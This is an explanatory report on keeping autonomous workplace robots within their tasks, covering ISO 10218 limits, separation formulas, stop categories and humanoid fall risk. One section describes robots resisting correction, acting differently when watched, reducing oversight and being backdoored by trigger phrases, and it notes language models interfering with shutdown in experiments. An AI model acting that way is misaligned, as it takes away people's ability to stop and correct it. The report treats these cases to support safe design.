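# Keeping autonomous workplace robots within their assigned tasks

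## What an assigned task is and how a robot can leave it

Autonomous workplace robots do physical work in factories, warehouses and hospitals without a person steering each movement. The employer defines a robot's assigned task by approving which actions it may perform, on which objects, where, when and on whose orders. For a welding arm, a fence that keeps people away from the moving machinery deals with most of what can go wrong. A robot that drives through a building, picks things up and takes instructions in ordinary language can also fetch the wrong goods or follow the wrong person's orders, which a fence doesn't prevent.

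### Three kinds of robot at work

Fixed arms are the oldest kind of workplace robot and by far the most numerous. They weld, stack pallets or load machines from one spot, usually inside a fence. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts them using the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". According to IFR's September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had 5 million of them in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China.

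Mobile robots carry loads from place to place, mostly on wheels, and some have an arm on top. The available figures are for sales, and IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025. IFR took that number from a sample of 238 service-robot suppliers and does not project it to the whole industry, so it is a poor guide to how many robots are in use.

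Humanoids have two arms and a roughly human outline, on legs or a wheeled base. The same IFR release reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) were sold in 2025 for commercial and professional use. According to the release, most current applications are specialised and often depend on teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives a much larger figure, about 18,000 shipments in 2025 for China alone. IFR leaves out small humanoids and those for research or entertainment, which probably explains much of the gap. Buyers wanted some of the 7,000 only to collect training data for AI models, according to a Bulgarian report that relays Euronews, Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, and carmakers testing humanoids usually run fewer than ten.

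Humanoids have only begun to leave fenced areas. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes a legged humanoid named Digit, which has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation for customers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, so essentially all of those hours were spent behind them. In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* puts early access in the first half of 2027 and general sale at the end of that year.

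Other companies' plans have similar timelines. The logistics company GXO plans to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids from the manufacturer Apptronik over four years if trials starting in 2027 succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Volvo has put wheeled Aeon humanoids on its factory floor in Ghent, but they are there for training and validation, according to Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*. BMW's Leipzig factory may be further along. Hexagon, which makes Aeon, reported in June 2026 that the robot had begun production tasks there, according to eWEEK's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*, though this is the vendor's own account. The rules are also unfinished, and an ISO panel on robots that can lose their balance expects to publish its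 standard by mid-2028, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint.

### From an instruction to a motor

A warehouse might use a wheeled robot with an arm to carry totes (plastic bins of goods) from a storage zone to a packing zone. The shift leader enters an order to bring tote 417 to packing bench 3.

The order goes to the task controller, the program or model that decides what the robot does next. It breaks the order into steps: drive to the rack, find the tote, grip and lift it, drive to the bench, set it down. For each step, the motion controller computes a path, which gives the position and speed of every wheel and joint at every moment. The drives, which are the power electronics of the motors, then feed each motor the current it needs to follow that path. Sensors measure how far the motor has really turned, and the drive corrects any error. Digit 5 has 30 motors, and InfoCity's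 *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) gives a rate of about 1,000 control operations a second at the level of the drives. A drive works with a target speed and a measured speed and receives no information about the order, so it will turn the wheel just as precisely when the path leads to the wrong bench.

A separate computer, the safety controller, runs alongside this chain and can slow or stop the drives whatever the task controller has requested. It has few inputs, typically the emergency-stop buttons, a laser scanner that detects people nearby, and speed measurements. If someone comes too close, it triggers a protective stop, which, unlike an emergency stop, does not require anyone to press a button. According to techAU, Digit 5 has such a controller, which can make the robot sit down as well as stop. These commands may have their own protocol, and heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the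 safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes one on an earlier Digit.

Engineers deliberately limit the safety controller to comparing a few measurements with fixed limits, which is simple enough for them to estimate how often it will fail. As a result, the controller has no information about most of the assigned task. For example, it can't detect that a robot has taken tote 418 instead of tote 417 if the robot stays within its speed limit.

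Some manufacturers want a robot's safety and functional systems to share more information. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" must exchange information often and with far more context, so that the robot stops when conditions are unsafe and otherwise keeps working. This would be useful, because a robot that halts whenever anything moves nearby gets little done. But if the context comes from software that recognises people and their poses, the stop is only as dependable as that software.

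### What a learned controller changes

When a robot arm runs a fixed program, its assigned task is nearly the same as the program. An engineer can list and approve every motion the arm will make, and the arm departs from that list only if something breaks or someone changes the code. The Wall Street Journal report calls such machines "deterministic," in contrast to humanoids that use AI to do several jobs, which are "probabilistic" because they operate on statistical likelihoods.

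A learned controller gets its behaviour from training data rather than from a written list of actions. Volvo's robots in Ghent, for example, learn a task by copying demonstrations. Demonstrations show what to do in the situations they cover, but they contain much less information about what a robot should never do.

Tests of a learned controller therefore produce a success rate that applies only to the conditions of the test. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) cites a result from Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, whose robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model that had not trained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Success rates are much higher in narrow factory work. City News Service reports that humanoids loading and unloading parts at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, keep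 a success rate above 98% after some 15,000 rounds of training in gripping. Oil stains, changing light and people walking past had made the work harder on the shop floor than in the laboratory. The robots have handled over 60,000 parts in a year, so if the rate is per part, it allows for as many as 1,200 failures.

Most of those failures were probably missed grips, and a robot that misses its grip has failed at its task without leaving it. A success rate alone does not show whether the robot dropped a part or put it somewhere it should never have gone.

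Trained models can also operate below the task controller. As the title of NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* indicates, one such model coordinates the movements of Digit's body, which is the motion controller's job in the chain above. Approving the decision to lift a tote then no longer determines exactly how the limbs will move.

A language-model planner is a large language model that turns an instruction into a sequence of robot actions, so the shift leader can type or say any instruction. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that act on free-form instructions and sensor data, and points out how much an instruction leaves out. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but would never think to say so. The paper also describes how the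 model can produce a sensible plan and the robot can then do something else, so a supervisor who approves the written plan may not have approved what the robot does. Many of these models are also too large to run on the robot. They run in a data centre, so control of the robot depends on a network connection and can be disrupted by any problem with that connection.

### The five bounds of an assigned task

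An assigned task has five bounds. For the tote robot they might look like this:

| Bound | What the approval covers | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Driving, and gripping, lifting and setting down totes | Pushing a parked pallet aside |
| Objects | Totes in the storage racks that have an order against them | Taking a tote from the returns shelf |
| Space and time | Both zones and the marked lane between them, from 6:00 to 22:00 | Driving down the packers' walkway |
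| Operators | The shift leader and the warehouse's order system | Carrying out a lorry driver's request |
| Obedience to a stop | Halting at any stop signal and staying halted until an entitled person restarts the robot | Moving off again because an order is overdue |

Machines can check some of these limits far more easily than others. Limits on space are easy to check because decades of mathematical work support methods for keeping a robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states, which is how Sinha and colleagues define physical safety. Limits on time are simple if they depend only on the clock, but harder if they depend on circumstances. In their example, cutting a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. Limits on actions and objects depend on what things are for. A robot can't learn from measuring distances that a blanket should not lie on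 a space heater, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. Limits on objects are easier to enforce in a warehouse than in a home, because the employer can put a barcode on every tote and forbid the robot to lift anything without one.

Breaking a bound need not hurt anybody. Suppose a label has a smudge on it, the camera software takes 471 for 417, and the robot delivers the wrong tote to bench 3. It has kept to its lane and its speed limit throughout, and the safety controller has had no cause to act. A customer receives the wrong parcel. (With medicines in a hospital, the same mistake could be grave.)

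If a pallet blocks its lane, the tote robot might take the packers' walkway. The Aeon robots in Ghent give an idea of the forces involved. Each weighs 60 kg and can carry up to 10 kg at 2.4 metres a second, about the pace of a light jog. The tote robot's safety controller should still stop it when the scanner detects a packer. But the robot would have very little distance to brake if someone stepped out from behind a rack, and whoever laid out the walkway assumed that no robot would be there.

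### Five ways of leaving the task

The robot in the walkway could have got there by any of five routes, and each calls for a different remedy.

A robot may leave its task because it has malfunctioned. For example, a sensor may drift, so that the software places the robot in its lane when it is two metres to the left. A legged robot, such as a humanoid, can also fall on someone if it loses power. The Wall Street Journal report mentions viral videos of two mishaps, in which one humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Both look like malfunctions, though the report gives no causes. Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone.

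Or every part worked and the planner misread the instruction. The shift leader typed "go round the pallet", meaning by the other lane.

A robot that pursues its task by unapproved means can easily seem to have misread the task. Here the planner has the correct order, which is to get tote 417 to bench 3 as soon as possible. The walkway is the quickest route, and nothing in the planner's objective counts against using it. Sinha and colleagues give the domestic example of a robot that sweeps rubbish under the rug. The floor looks clean, which may be all that anyone measured. Clearer instructions help little against this, because the robot already has the right goal but no limit on how it may achieve it.

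A robot may also leave its task because an outsider has taken control of it. Sinha and colleagues describe outsiders sending unauthorised motion commands over the network, editing warning signs out of the camera images so that the robot enters a hazardous area, or planting a trigger phrase in the training data that later switches off cautious behaviour. An outsider here is anyone not entitled to give the order, which can include an employee. Sinha and colleagues say misuse starts with people who only want to see whether the robot will comply with a mildly unsafe request.

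Lastly, a robot can resist correction. Its supervisor orders it back, and it carries on because its software treats the order as an obstacle to the delivery. In theory, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to stay on even if its goal is harmless, because a machine that has been switched off delivers nothing. Sinha and colleagues add that a robot could behave differently when people are watching, or alter its surroundings to reduce oversight, but they state that they are discussing hypothetical systems. Whether a robot at work could rebel in this way is disputed.

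Loss of control is narrower than leaving the task. It occurs when the people responsible for a robot can no longer direct, correct or stop it, whatever brought the robot into the walkway. A misread instruction or an unapproved shortcut is not loss of control if the shift leader can call the robot back. A malfunction is loss of control only if the robot stops responding to new orders and the stop also fails. A takeover is loss of control once the robot follows the intruder's commands and the staff cannot halt it. While the red button on its side still works, the staff can stop the robot even though they cannot steer it. Resistance to correction is loss of control whenever it succeeds. If it fails because the stop acts directly on the drives and the planner cannot override it, the attempt is a serious warning, but people are still in charge.

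Staff can also have less control over a robot than they think even when it is behaving correctly. If the tote robot's stop circuit fails and nobody tests it, the robot can keep carrying the right totes to the right benches for months. Staff can still direct it through the task controller, so they will discover the fault only when that software hangs while the robot is moving and they need the stop circuit.

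## Limits on where a robot moves, how fast and how hard

Engineers can hold a robot to part of its assigned task without knowing how it makes decisions. They set limits on where it may move, how fast and how hard it may press, and a separate device stops it at those limits. The main international rules for these limits are in ISO 10218, a safety standard for industrial robots revised in 2025. Part 1 applies to robot manufacturers and Part 2 to integrators, the firms that combine a robot, its tools and its surroundings into a working installation.

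### Why the safety controller is separate

A safety controller enforces the robot's speed limit with its own processors, program and connection to the drives, separate from those of the task controller. If the task controller enforced the limit instead, one program would both set the robot's speed and check it, so a bug that made it set a dangerous speed could also disable the check. The safety controller usually has two processors that compare results, and it stops the robot if the results differ.

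Keeping the safety controller separate also helps with updates. A company may retrain a learned controller every few weeks, and nobody can predict everything the new version will do. The safety controller's program does not change, so the same limits apply to the new version.

With this arrangement, the robot stays within its limits whatever the task controller requests, even if that controller has crashed, misread an instruction or been taken over by an intruder. This depends on the sensors and safety controller working, the brakes performing as they did when measured, and an engineer having entered the right limits. It also depends on the task controller being unable to change those limits. If a robot has a slow and a fast setting, for example, its safety depends on whatever selects the setting.

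In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) kept to this rule when they added AI to two robot cells in working factories. Their camera unit used a neural network to track where people stood over several shifts, then proposed a new size for the zone in which the robot must stop. The unit had no part in the safety controller's signals. A safety engineer had to review each proposal, and any new zone had to go through the usual acceptance procedure. If the camera mistook a trolley for a person, the proposal got worse but the existing protection stayed the same. The two companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. An engineer who approved proposals without checking them would still let the camera's mistakes affect the cell's safety.

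### Fences, interlocks and light curtains

The simplest limit is a fence. It keeps people out of the robot's reach, so the arm can't hit them whatever it does. People still have to go in to clear jams and change tools, so the fence needs a gate. The gate needs an interlock, a switch that triggers a protective stop when someone opens the gate. Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because somebody may still be inside. A person has to press a reset button, which integrators place outside the fence where that person can see the whole cell.

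A cell can meet ISO 10218 without any fence, as Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, points out. She led the group that wrote the new edition. A light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams across an opening, also triggers a stop when someone walks through it. But it doesn't hold anyone back, so the robot must come to rest before the person gets to it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the rule for placing the curtain:

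S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand. T is the total time the system takes to stop the robot. C allows for the distance a hand can reach through the curtain before a beam detects it, and equals 8 × (d − 14), where d is the thickness in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For a walking person, if T is 0.4 seconds and d is 30 mm, C is 128 mm and the curtain must stand at least 768 mm from the danger.

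This rule is hard to apply to a humanoid. A walking humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride. It may also be walking towards the curtain, so the two speeds add up. The paper therefore uses the longest stopping time measured, restricts the robot's route and speed, and does not claim a certified distance.

### Limits on axes, space and speed

Other limits apply to the robot's own movement. The most basic is a steel block that stops an arm from turning any further. ISO 10218-1 also allows limits in software. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition treats these as full safety functions. The safety controller reads the angle of every joint, calculates where the arm and its tool are, and stops the robot if any part leaves an approved volume. Dynamic limits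 change while the robot works. For example, an arm might be allowed to move through the whole cell while the gate is closed, but be kept out of the half nearest the loading table when a worker steps up to the table.

A robot arm keeps moving after it crosses a software limit. If it needs 0.15 m to brake, it will stop at least that far past the limit, so the integrator has to set the limit well inside the real boundary. The braking distance grows with speed and changes with the load and with how far the arm is extended. ISO 10218-1 therefore requires measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension. Hartmann and colleagues explain that this requirement now applies only to robots without a newer safety function that limits the stopping time or distance directly.

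Speed limits depend on what people are doing nearby. When a worker stands inside the cell and steers the arm by hand to teach it a movement, the robot must keep to a reduced speed. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the maximum as 250 mm/s, slow enough for an alert person to step back. For automatic work, the integrator can set a higher limit, which the safety controller then monitors.

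### Keeping a distance from people

A fixed speed limit wastes time when nobody is nearby. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot runs fast in an empty area, slows as a person approaches and stops before contact. A laser scanner or another approved sensor measures the distance to the person.

The robot has to begin braking early enough. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 for people and robots that share a workspace, gave a formula for the smallest permissible distance, which *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) reproduces:

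S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

For example, a person might walk at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Sr | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
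| Ss | The robot's movement while it brakes | Measured | 0.15 |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor registers it | Depends on the sensor | 0.20 |
| Zd | Possible error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor | 0.10 |
| Zr | Possible error in the robot's measured position | Depends on the robot | 0.02 |
| S | Smallest permissible distance | Sum | 1.21 |

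If the person comes closer than 1.21 m while the arm is still moving towards them at 1.0 m/s, the safety controller must stop the arm. Since 2016, ISO has moved the formula into Annex L of ISO 10218-2, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The contents list in ISO (2025) marks that annex as normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet its requirements. Bajrami and colleagues write that the 2025 revision also refined the calculation. An integrator should therefore take the exact definitions and constants from Annex L, though the sum above still shows how the distance is worked out.

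The person's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.21 m. Running the same arm at 2.0 m/s with the same brakes would double its stopping time, quadruple its stopping distance and raise S to 2.24 m. Both values of S assume that the person walks at 1.6 m/s. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds that the slower arm needs, and could reach it before it has stopped.

Engineers can turn the calculation round and ask how fast a robot may go when a person is at a given distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual answer:

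v = √(p² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − p

Here v is the robot's highest allowed speed, p the person's speed, a the robot's braking rate, T its reaction time and d the current distance. C now stands for the smallest gap that must remain. With their values (p = 1.6 m/s, a = 2.5 m/s², T = 0.15 s and C = 0.25 m), the robot may move at about 1.4 m/s when the person is 2 m away and about 0.57 m/s at 1 m, and it must stand still at 0.49 m.

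The usual speed rule leaves a robot arm little time for work in busy surroundings. Parma and colleagues ran a simulation of just over four hours using recorded human movements. An arm under the rule averaged 15% of its planned pace and finished 41 laps of its route, while one free to swerve round the person finished 994. That gap overstates the benefit of swerving, because an arm that swerves freely can hit the equipment around it.

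A wide protective zone lets a robot move fast but stops it whenever somebody walks past, while a narrow zone requires it to move more slowly or brake harder. Bajrami and colleagues replayed the recorded traffic against several zones that all satisfied the separation rule, and compared the time lost to stops with the time lost to slow running. In one cell, their method cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, though confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing most of the data.

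Needless stops also tempt people to bypass the protection. An engineer at SICK, which makes laser scanners, argues in *More safety for humans and machines* (2025) that better-designed protection removes this temptation. SICK would profit from selling more sensors, but the point is plausible, since a worker who has to restart a robot forty times in a shift has a reason to cover the scanner. Integrators feel the pressure too, and in a German survey that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% of them said that safety standards limit what robots can achieve alongside people.

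### Limits on contact force

When a person and a robot have to work close enough to touch, power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it may be. The permissible force is higher when the robot's arm bumps a shoulder in passing, because the shoulder can recoil, than when the arm traps a hand against a table and goes on pressing. ISO 10218-2 lists limits for 29 regions of the body, which come from the pain thresholds in ISO/TS 15066.

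Force and pressure have separate limits. If an arm pushes with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg, through a soft pad of 10 cm², the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through an edge of half a square centimetre gives 100. Integrators must therefore measure both force and pressure where contact is likely, with the real tool in place. They can lower both by rounding edges, adding padding or reducing the speed. Hartmann and colleagues expect keeping people at a distance will often remain the better choice for fast work.

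### Zones and scanners for mobile robots

ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of a robot's mobility, even when an approved arm is mounted on a mobile base. Manufacturers use ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, for the base. The tote robot therefore needs both standards, one for the arm and one for the base. ISO 10218-2 also excludes places open to the public, so it does not apply to a delivery robot in a hospital corridor that visitors use.

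Under ISO 3691-4, whoever lays out the site divides it into zones according to who may enter and how much room people have to get out of the way. The zone determines the truck's permitted speed and the protection it needs. In a wide lane, a truck with a working scanner can run at normal speed. Where a gap is too narrow for a person to stand aside, the truck must run much slower or people must be kept out.

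The scanner usually sits low on the truck, where it sweeps a laser beam in a flat fan and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. Engineers define two fields inside that fan. An object in the outer warning field slows the robot, and an object in the inner protective field triggers a protective stop. A fixed robot cell can use the same two fields.

The protective field must be longer than the distance the robot needs to stop, so it has to grow with speed. Suppose the tote robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². At 1 m/s it needs 0.45 m to stop, and at 2 m/s it needs 1.4 m. The safety controller should choose the field from its own measurement of wheel speed. If the task controller chose it, a mistake could leave the robot moving at 2 m/s with the short field, and it would hit somebody the scanner had already detected.

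A field of this length protects a person standing in the lane, but it doesn't allow for someone walking into the lane. If a packer steps out from behind a rack half a metre ahead, the robot stops 5 cm short at 1 m/s and hits the packer at 2 m/s. Integrators can reduce this risk by lowering speeds at blind corners, installing mirrors, or adding barriers that make people step out further ahead of the robot. A flat beam at shin height also misses things above it, such as the raised forks of a parked truck.

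### What the 2025 edition changed

The 2011 edition named few safety functions and generally required the same reliability of all of them. Part 1 now requires more than 20, according to Nelson Shea, and much of the revision spells out what careful readers of the old edition had to infer. For each function, an integrator can look up what triggers it, what it must achieve and how reliable it must be. An integrator who wants a different level of reliability has to justify it with a fuller risk assessment. ISO's table of contents marks the list in Part 2 as normative, although IBF Solutions describes it as informative, meaning guidance only.

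ISO also divided robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts of no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. ISO allows its safety functions to be less reliable because the robot can do less harm if they fail. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II, which will include most industrial robots and certainly one that lifts full totes.

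The third change concerns robots that work with people. ISO 10218-2 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, and the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains in Part 1 that "collaborative" can describe only an application, which is the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surroundings. For example, the same light arm may be harmless when holding a sponge but dangerous when holding a knife.

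Cybersecurity is new in both parts of the standard. Many limits are now numbers in a configuration file, and anyone who can edit that file can widen them. Manufacturers and integrators must assess this threat and guard against unauthorised access. The standard also requires checksums for safety settings. A checksum is a short code calculated from the settings, and it changes if somebody alters one of them. A technician can check for changes by comparing it with the code recorded when the engineers approved the cell.

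### How often a safety function may fail

ISO grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). The grade depends mainly on the expected number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from working, as when a relay sticks and no longer cuts the power. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily doesn't count as dangerous.

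The rates are easier to picture for a whole fleet. If 2,000 robots each run for 6,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 12 million hours. With one safety function per robot, the grades allow the following:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Fleet failures per year | Where ISO 10218 uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 36 to 120 | Usual level for Class I robots |
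| PL c | 1 to 3 in a million | 12 to 36 | Default for the emergency stop |
| PL d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶) | 1.2 to 12 | Default for the protective stop and reduced speed |

At PL d, between 1.2 and 12 robots a year would lose the function. That loss can injure someone only if the robot has to use the function before anyone notices the fault. If a protective stop fails on Monday evening and a test finds the fault on Tuesday morning, only a person who gets in the robot's way during the night is in danger. Designers usually reach PL d with two independent channels, so that the robot can still stop if one part breaks, and the hourly rate already accounts for this.

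The fleet figure is too low in one respect, because a real robot has several safety functions. The rates are also calculated from component data and circuit layout, not from counts of failures in factories. And they don't include badly chosen limits. If an engineer makes a scanner's field half a metre too short, the stop function can work every time and still stop the robot too late.

### The wrong object, the wrong bench, the wrong customer

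The tote robot can keep within all these limits and still take the wrong tote, or carry the right one to bench 4 instead of bench 3. Tighter limits on where it can go would prevent only some of these mistakes. The integrator can shut the robot out of the returns area, but the robot must be able to reach both benches, because the next order may be for bench 4.

Picking up the wrong object can also make the limits wrong. An integrator tests contact forces with particular tools and workpieces. A robot that picks up a box knife instead of a roll of tape may press no harder than before and still cut someone, and a load much heavier than expected can lengthen the braking distance. The safety controller can't correct for this without software that recognises objects. A scanner can't detect a wrong destination or customer, because bench 3 and bench 4 are the same shape and the customer's name exists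 only in the order.

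## Stopping a robot safely

No safety function stops the tote robot when it heads for the wrong bench, so somebody has to notice and press a button. Depending on the design, that button either cuts the power immediately or leaves the motors on long enough to brake. Cutting the power immediately can make a two-legged robot fall on someone standing nearby.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power.

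| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest | Emergency stop on a fixed arm |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then the power goes off | Emergency or protective stop on a fast or heavily loaded arm |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and stay powered to hold it still | Short pause while a worker loads a part |

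A Category 0 stop does not depend on the drives, so it works even when they have failed. A Category 1 stop is gentler and can keep the arm on its path while it slows. After a Category 2 stop, the robot can resume work immediately, but a fault in a powered drive could also make it move. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the current machinery directive in early 2027, therefore requires any stop that leaves the power on to be monitored.

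An emergency stop, which a person triggers, must be Category 0 or 1. A protective stop can be Category 0, 1 or 2. The European Union treats emergency stops as a backup to other protection, not a substitute for it, because people take time to react. Someone might need a second to see the danger and reach a nearby button, and an arm moving at 2 m/s travels two metres in that time.

### From the button to a motionless arm

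On a typical fixed arm, pressing the red button forces apart two electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. The safety controller monitors both circuits. When either one opens, the controller switches off the current to two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches in the motors' supply. Without that current, springs open the contactors, cutting power to the motors and the brakes in the joints. The brakes need current to stay released, so springs now clamp them shut and the arm stops.

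Most faults along this path also stop the arm. A cut wire has the same effect as a pressed button. If one contactor has welded shut, the other still cuts the power, and the safety controller detects the fault and blocks the next start.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, whose authors work at Siemens, gives failure rates for one of the company's reference designs of this kind. The paper puts the rate of dangerous failures at about 0.9 per billion hours for the emergency-stop button and 5 per billion hours for the controller together with its input and output modules. At those rates, a fleet of 2,000 robots running a combined 12 million hours a year would have one such failure about every 14 years, not counting contactor failures.

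The task controller has no part in this. It receives a message that the robot has stopped so that it can suspend its plan, but the stop doesn't depend on its reply. Otherwise, as with speed limits, the protection would depend on the component most likely to have caused the problem. A frozen program can't act on a stop command, and a planner in a distant data centre might act on it two seconds late. Software that treats the stop as an obstacle to its delivery might not act on it at all. Language models have interfered with their own shutdown in some experiments, which a later section examines. A "stop" icon on a tablet or a spoken "stop" usually goes through the task controller, so it is useful for pausing a robot that is working properly but is not an emergency stop.

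For a Category 1 stop, the safety controller first signals the drives to brake and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the controller cuts the power whether or not the drives have braked.

### Stops that nobody has to press

A technician teaching an arm a new movement has to stand inside the fence, where the gate's interlock no longer protects them. The technician holds an enabling device, a three-position switch that lets the arm move only while it is half pressed. Releasing the switch or squeezing it harder stops the arm, because a person who is startled or gets an electric shock may do either. The switch only permits movement, and the technician needs a separate control to command it. When a machine runs with its guards open, the European Union requires controls that work only while someone holds them. The machine must also run in reduced-risk conditions, with its other operating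 modes disabled.

A wireless link has no wire to break, so the sender transmits a steady stream of short messages, each with a number and a checksum. The receiver stops the robot if no new, valid message arrives within a set time. It uses the numbers to reject repeats, because a radio network can deliver an old "all clear" twice.

That waiting time adds to the robot's reaction time. If the wait is 0.2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s gets 0.32 m closer before the robot begins to stop. A shorter wait would reduce this distance, but brief radio dropouts would then halt the robot.

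### Restarting

Releasing an emergency stop must not set the machine moving. Under the European Union rules, it may only make a restart possible, and somebody then has to start the machine with a separate, deliberate action. If releasing the button restored its movement, the tote robot would immediately resume its unfinished order for tote 417, perhaps while a technician had a hand in the gripper. The person releasing the button may not be able to see that hand, and the cause of the stop may still be present.

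The safety controller keeps the robot stopped until the reset, so the task controller can't restart it to finish an overdue order. After the reset, the task controller should make a new plan, since someone may have moved the tote.

Some protective stops can end without anybody's help. The European Union lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this creates no hazard. If a packer crosses the tote robot's lane, the robot can wait and then continue once the scanner's field is clear. A robot in a fenced cell still has to wait until someone presses the reset button outside the gate.

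### Linked machines and whole fleets

Stopping one machine can make a connected one dangerous. If an arm stops while the conveyor feeding it keeps running, boxes pile up and fall off the end. European Union law therefore requires the stop controls of linked machines to also stop any connected equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. The integrator has to work out which equipment that is and mark what each button stops. A worker who wrongly believes that the conveyor's button has also stopped the arm is in more danger than one who knows the arm is still running.

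Fleets of mobile robots make this harder, because the machines near a given button change from minute to minute. A site could have one button that stops everything, but 500 robots halting wherever they are may block fire doors and escape routes. Stopping only the robots in one zone avoids some of that, but it depends on accurate tracking of which robots are there. A robot whose recorded position is wrong by two metres might keep moving inside the zone. It would be safer to stop every robot unless the system can confirm that it is outside the zone.

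Agility has turned to FORT Robotics, a maker of safety controls, for its fleets. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot, and systems that extend a robot's safety information beyond its own sensors. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the fleet software can also communicate with a plant's existing safety systems. Both articles describe products, but neither gives a measured time for stopping a fleet.

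### Isolating the energy before maintenance

A stopped robot isn't safe to repair, because its controls could start it again. Before reaching into the machinery, a technician switches off the main supply and locks the switch off with a personal padlock so nobody else can turn it back on. The technician then deals with the energy left in the machine: compressed air in the hoses, electrical charge in the drives, and the weight of a raised arm that will drop if someone releases its brake. Finally, the technician tries to start the robot to check that nothing happens.

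A mobile robot carries its own power source, so locking a wall switch doesn't cut its power. The technician has to disconnect the battery and secure the connector. A humanoid must first be seated or hung from a frame.

### Why a balancing robot falls

A wheeled robot with a broad base stays upright without power, but a walking humanoid needs its motors to correct its balance many times a second. If the power goes off in mid-stride, the humanoid falls. Machine-safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

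The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller's *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (September 2025), a survey for an engineering study group. Prather and Keller warn that a machine of that weight could trap whatever is beneath it. Digit 5 weighs almost twice as much, at 129 kg, according to Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos* (2026).

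Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how an early Digit robot with an external safety controller fell when communication with the controller failed. Stopping on a lost signal protects people from a fixed arm, but here it created a new danger. Agility then moved the safety controller onto the robot and added a Category 1 stop. Pressing the emergency stop now leaves the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, as heise online explains. Agility still judged this insufficient to protect people nearby and kept its robots behind barriers. The account is the company's own, but companies seldom invent failures of their own products.

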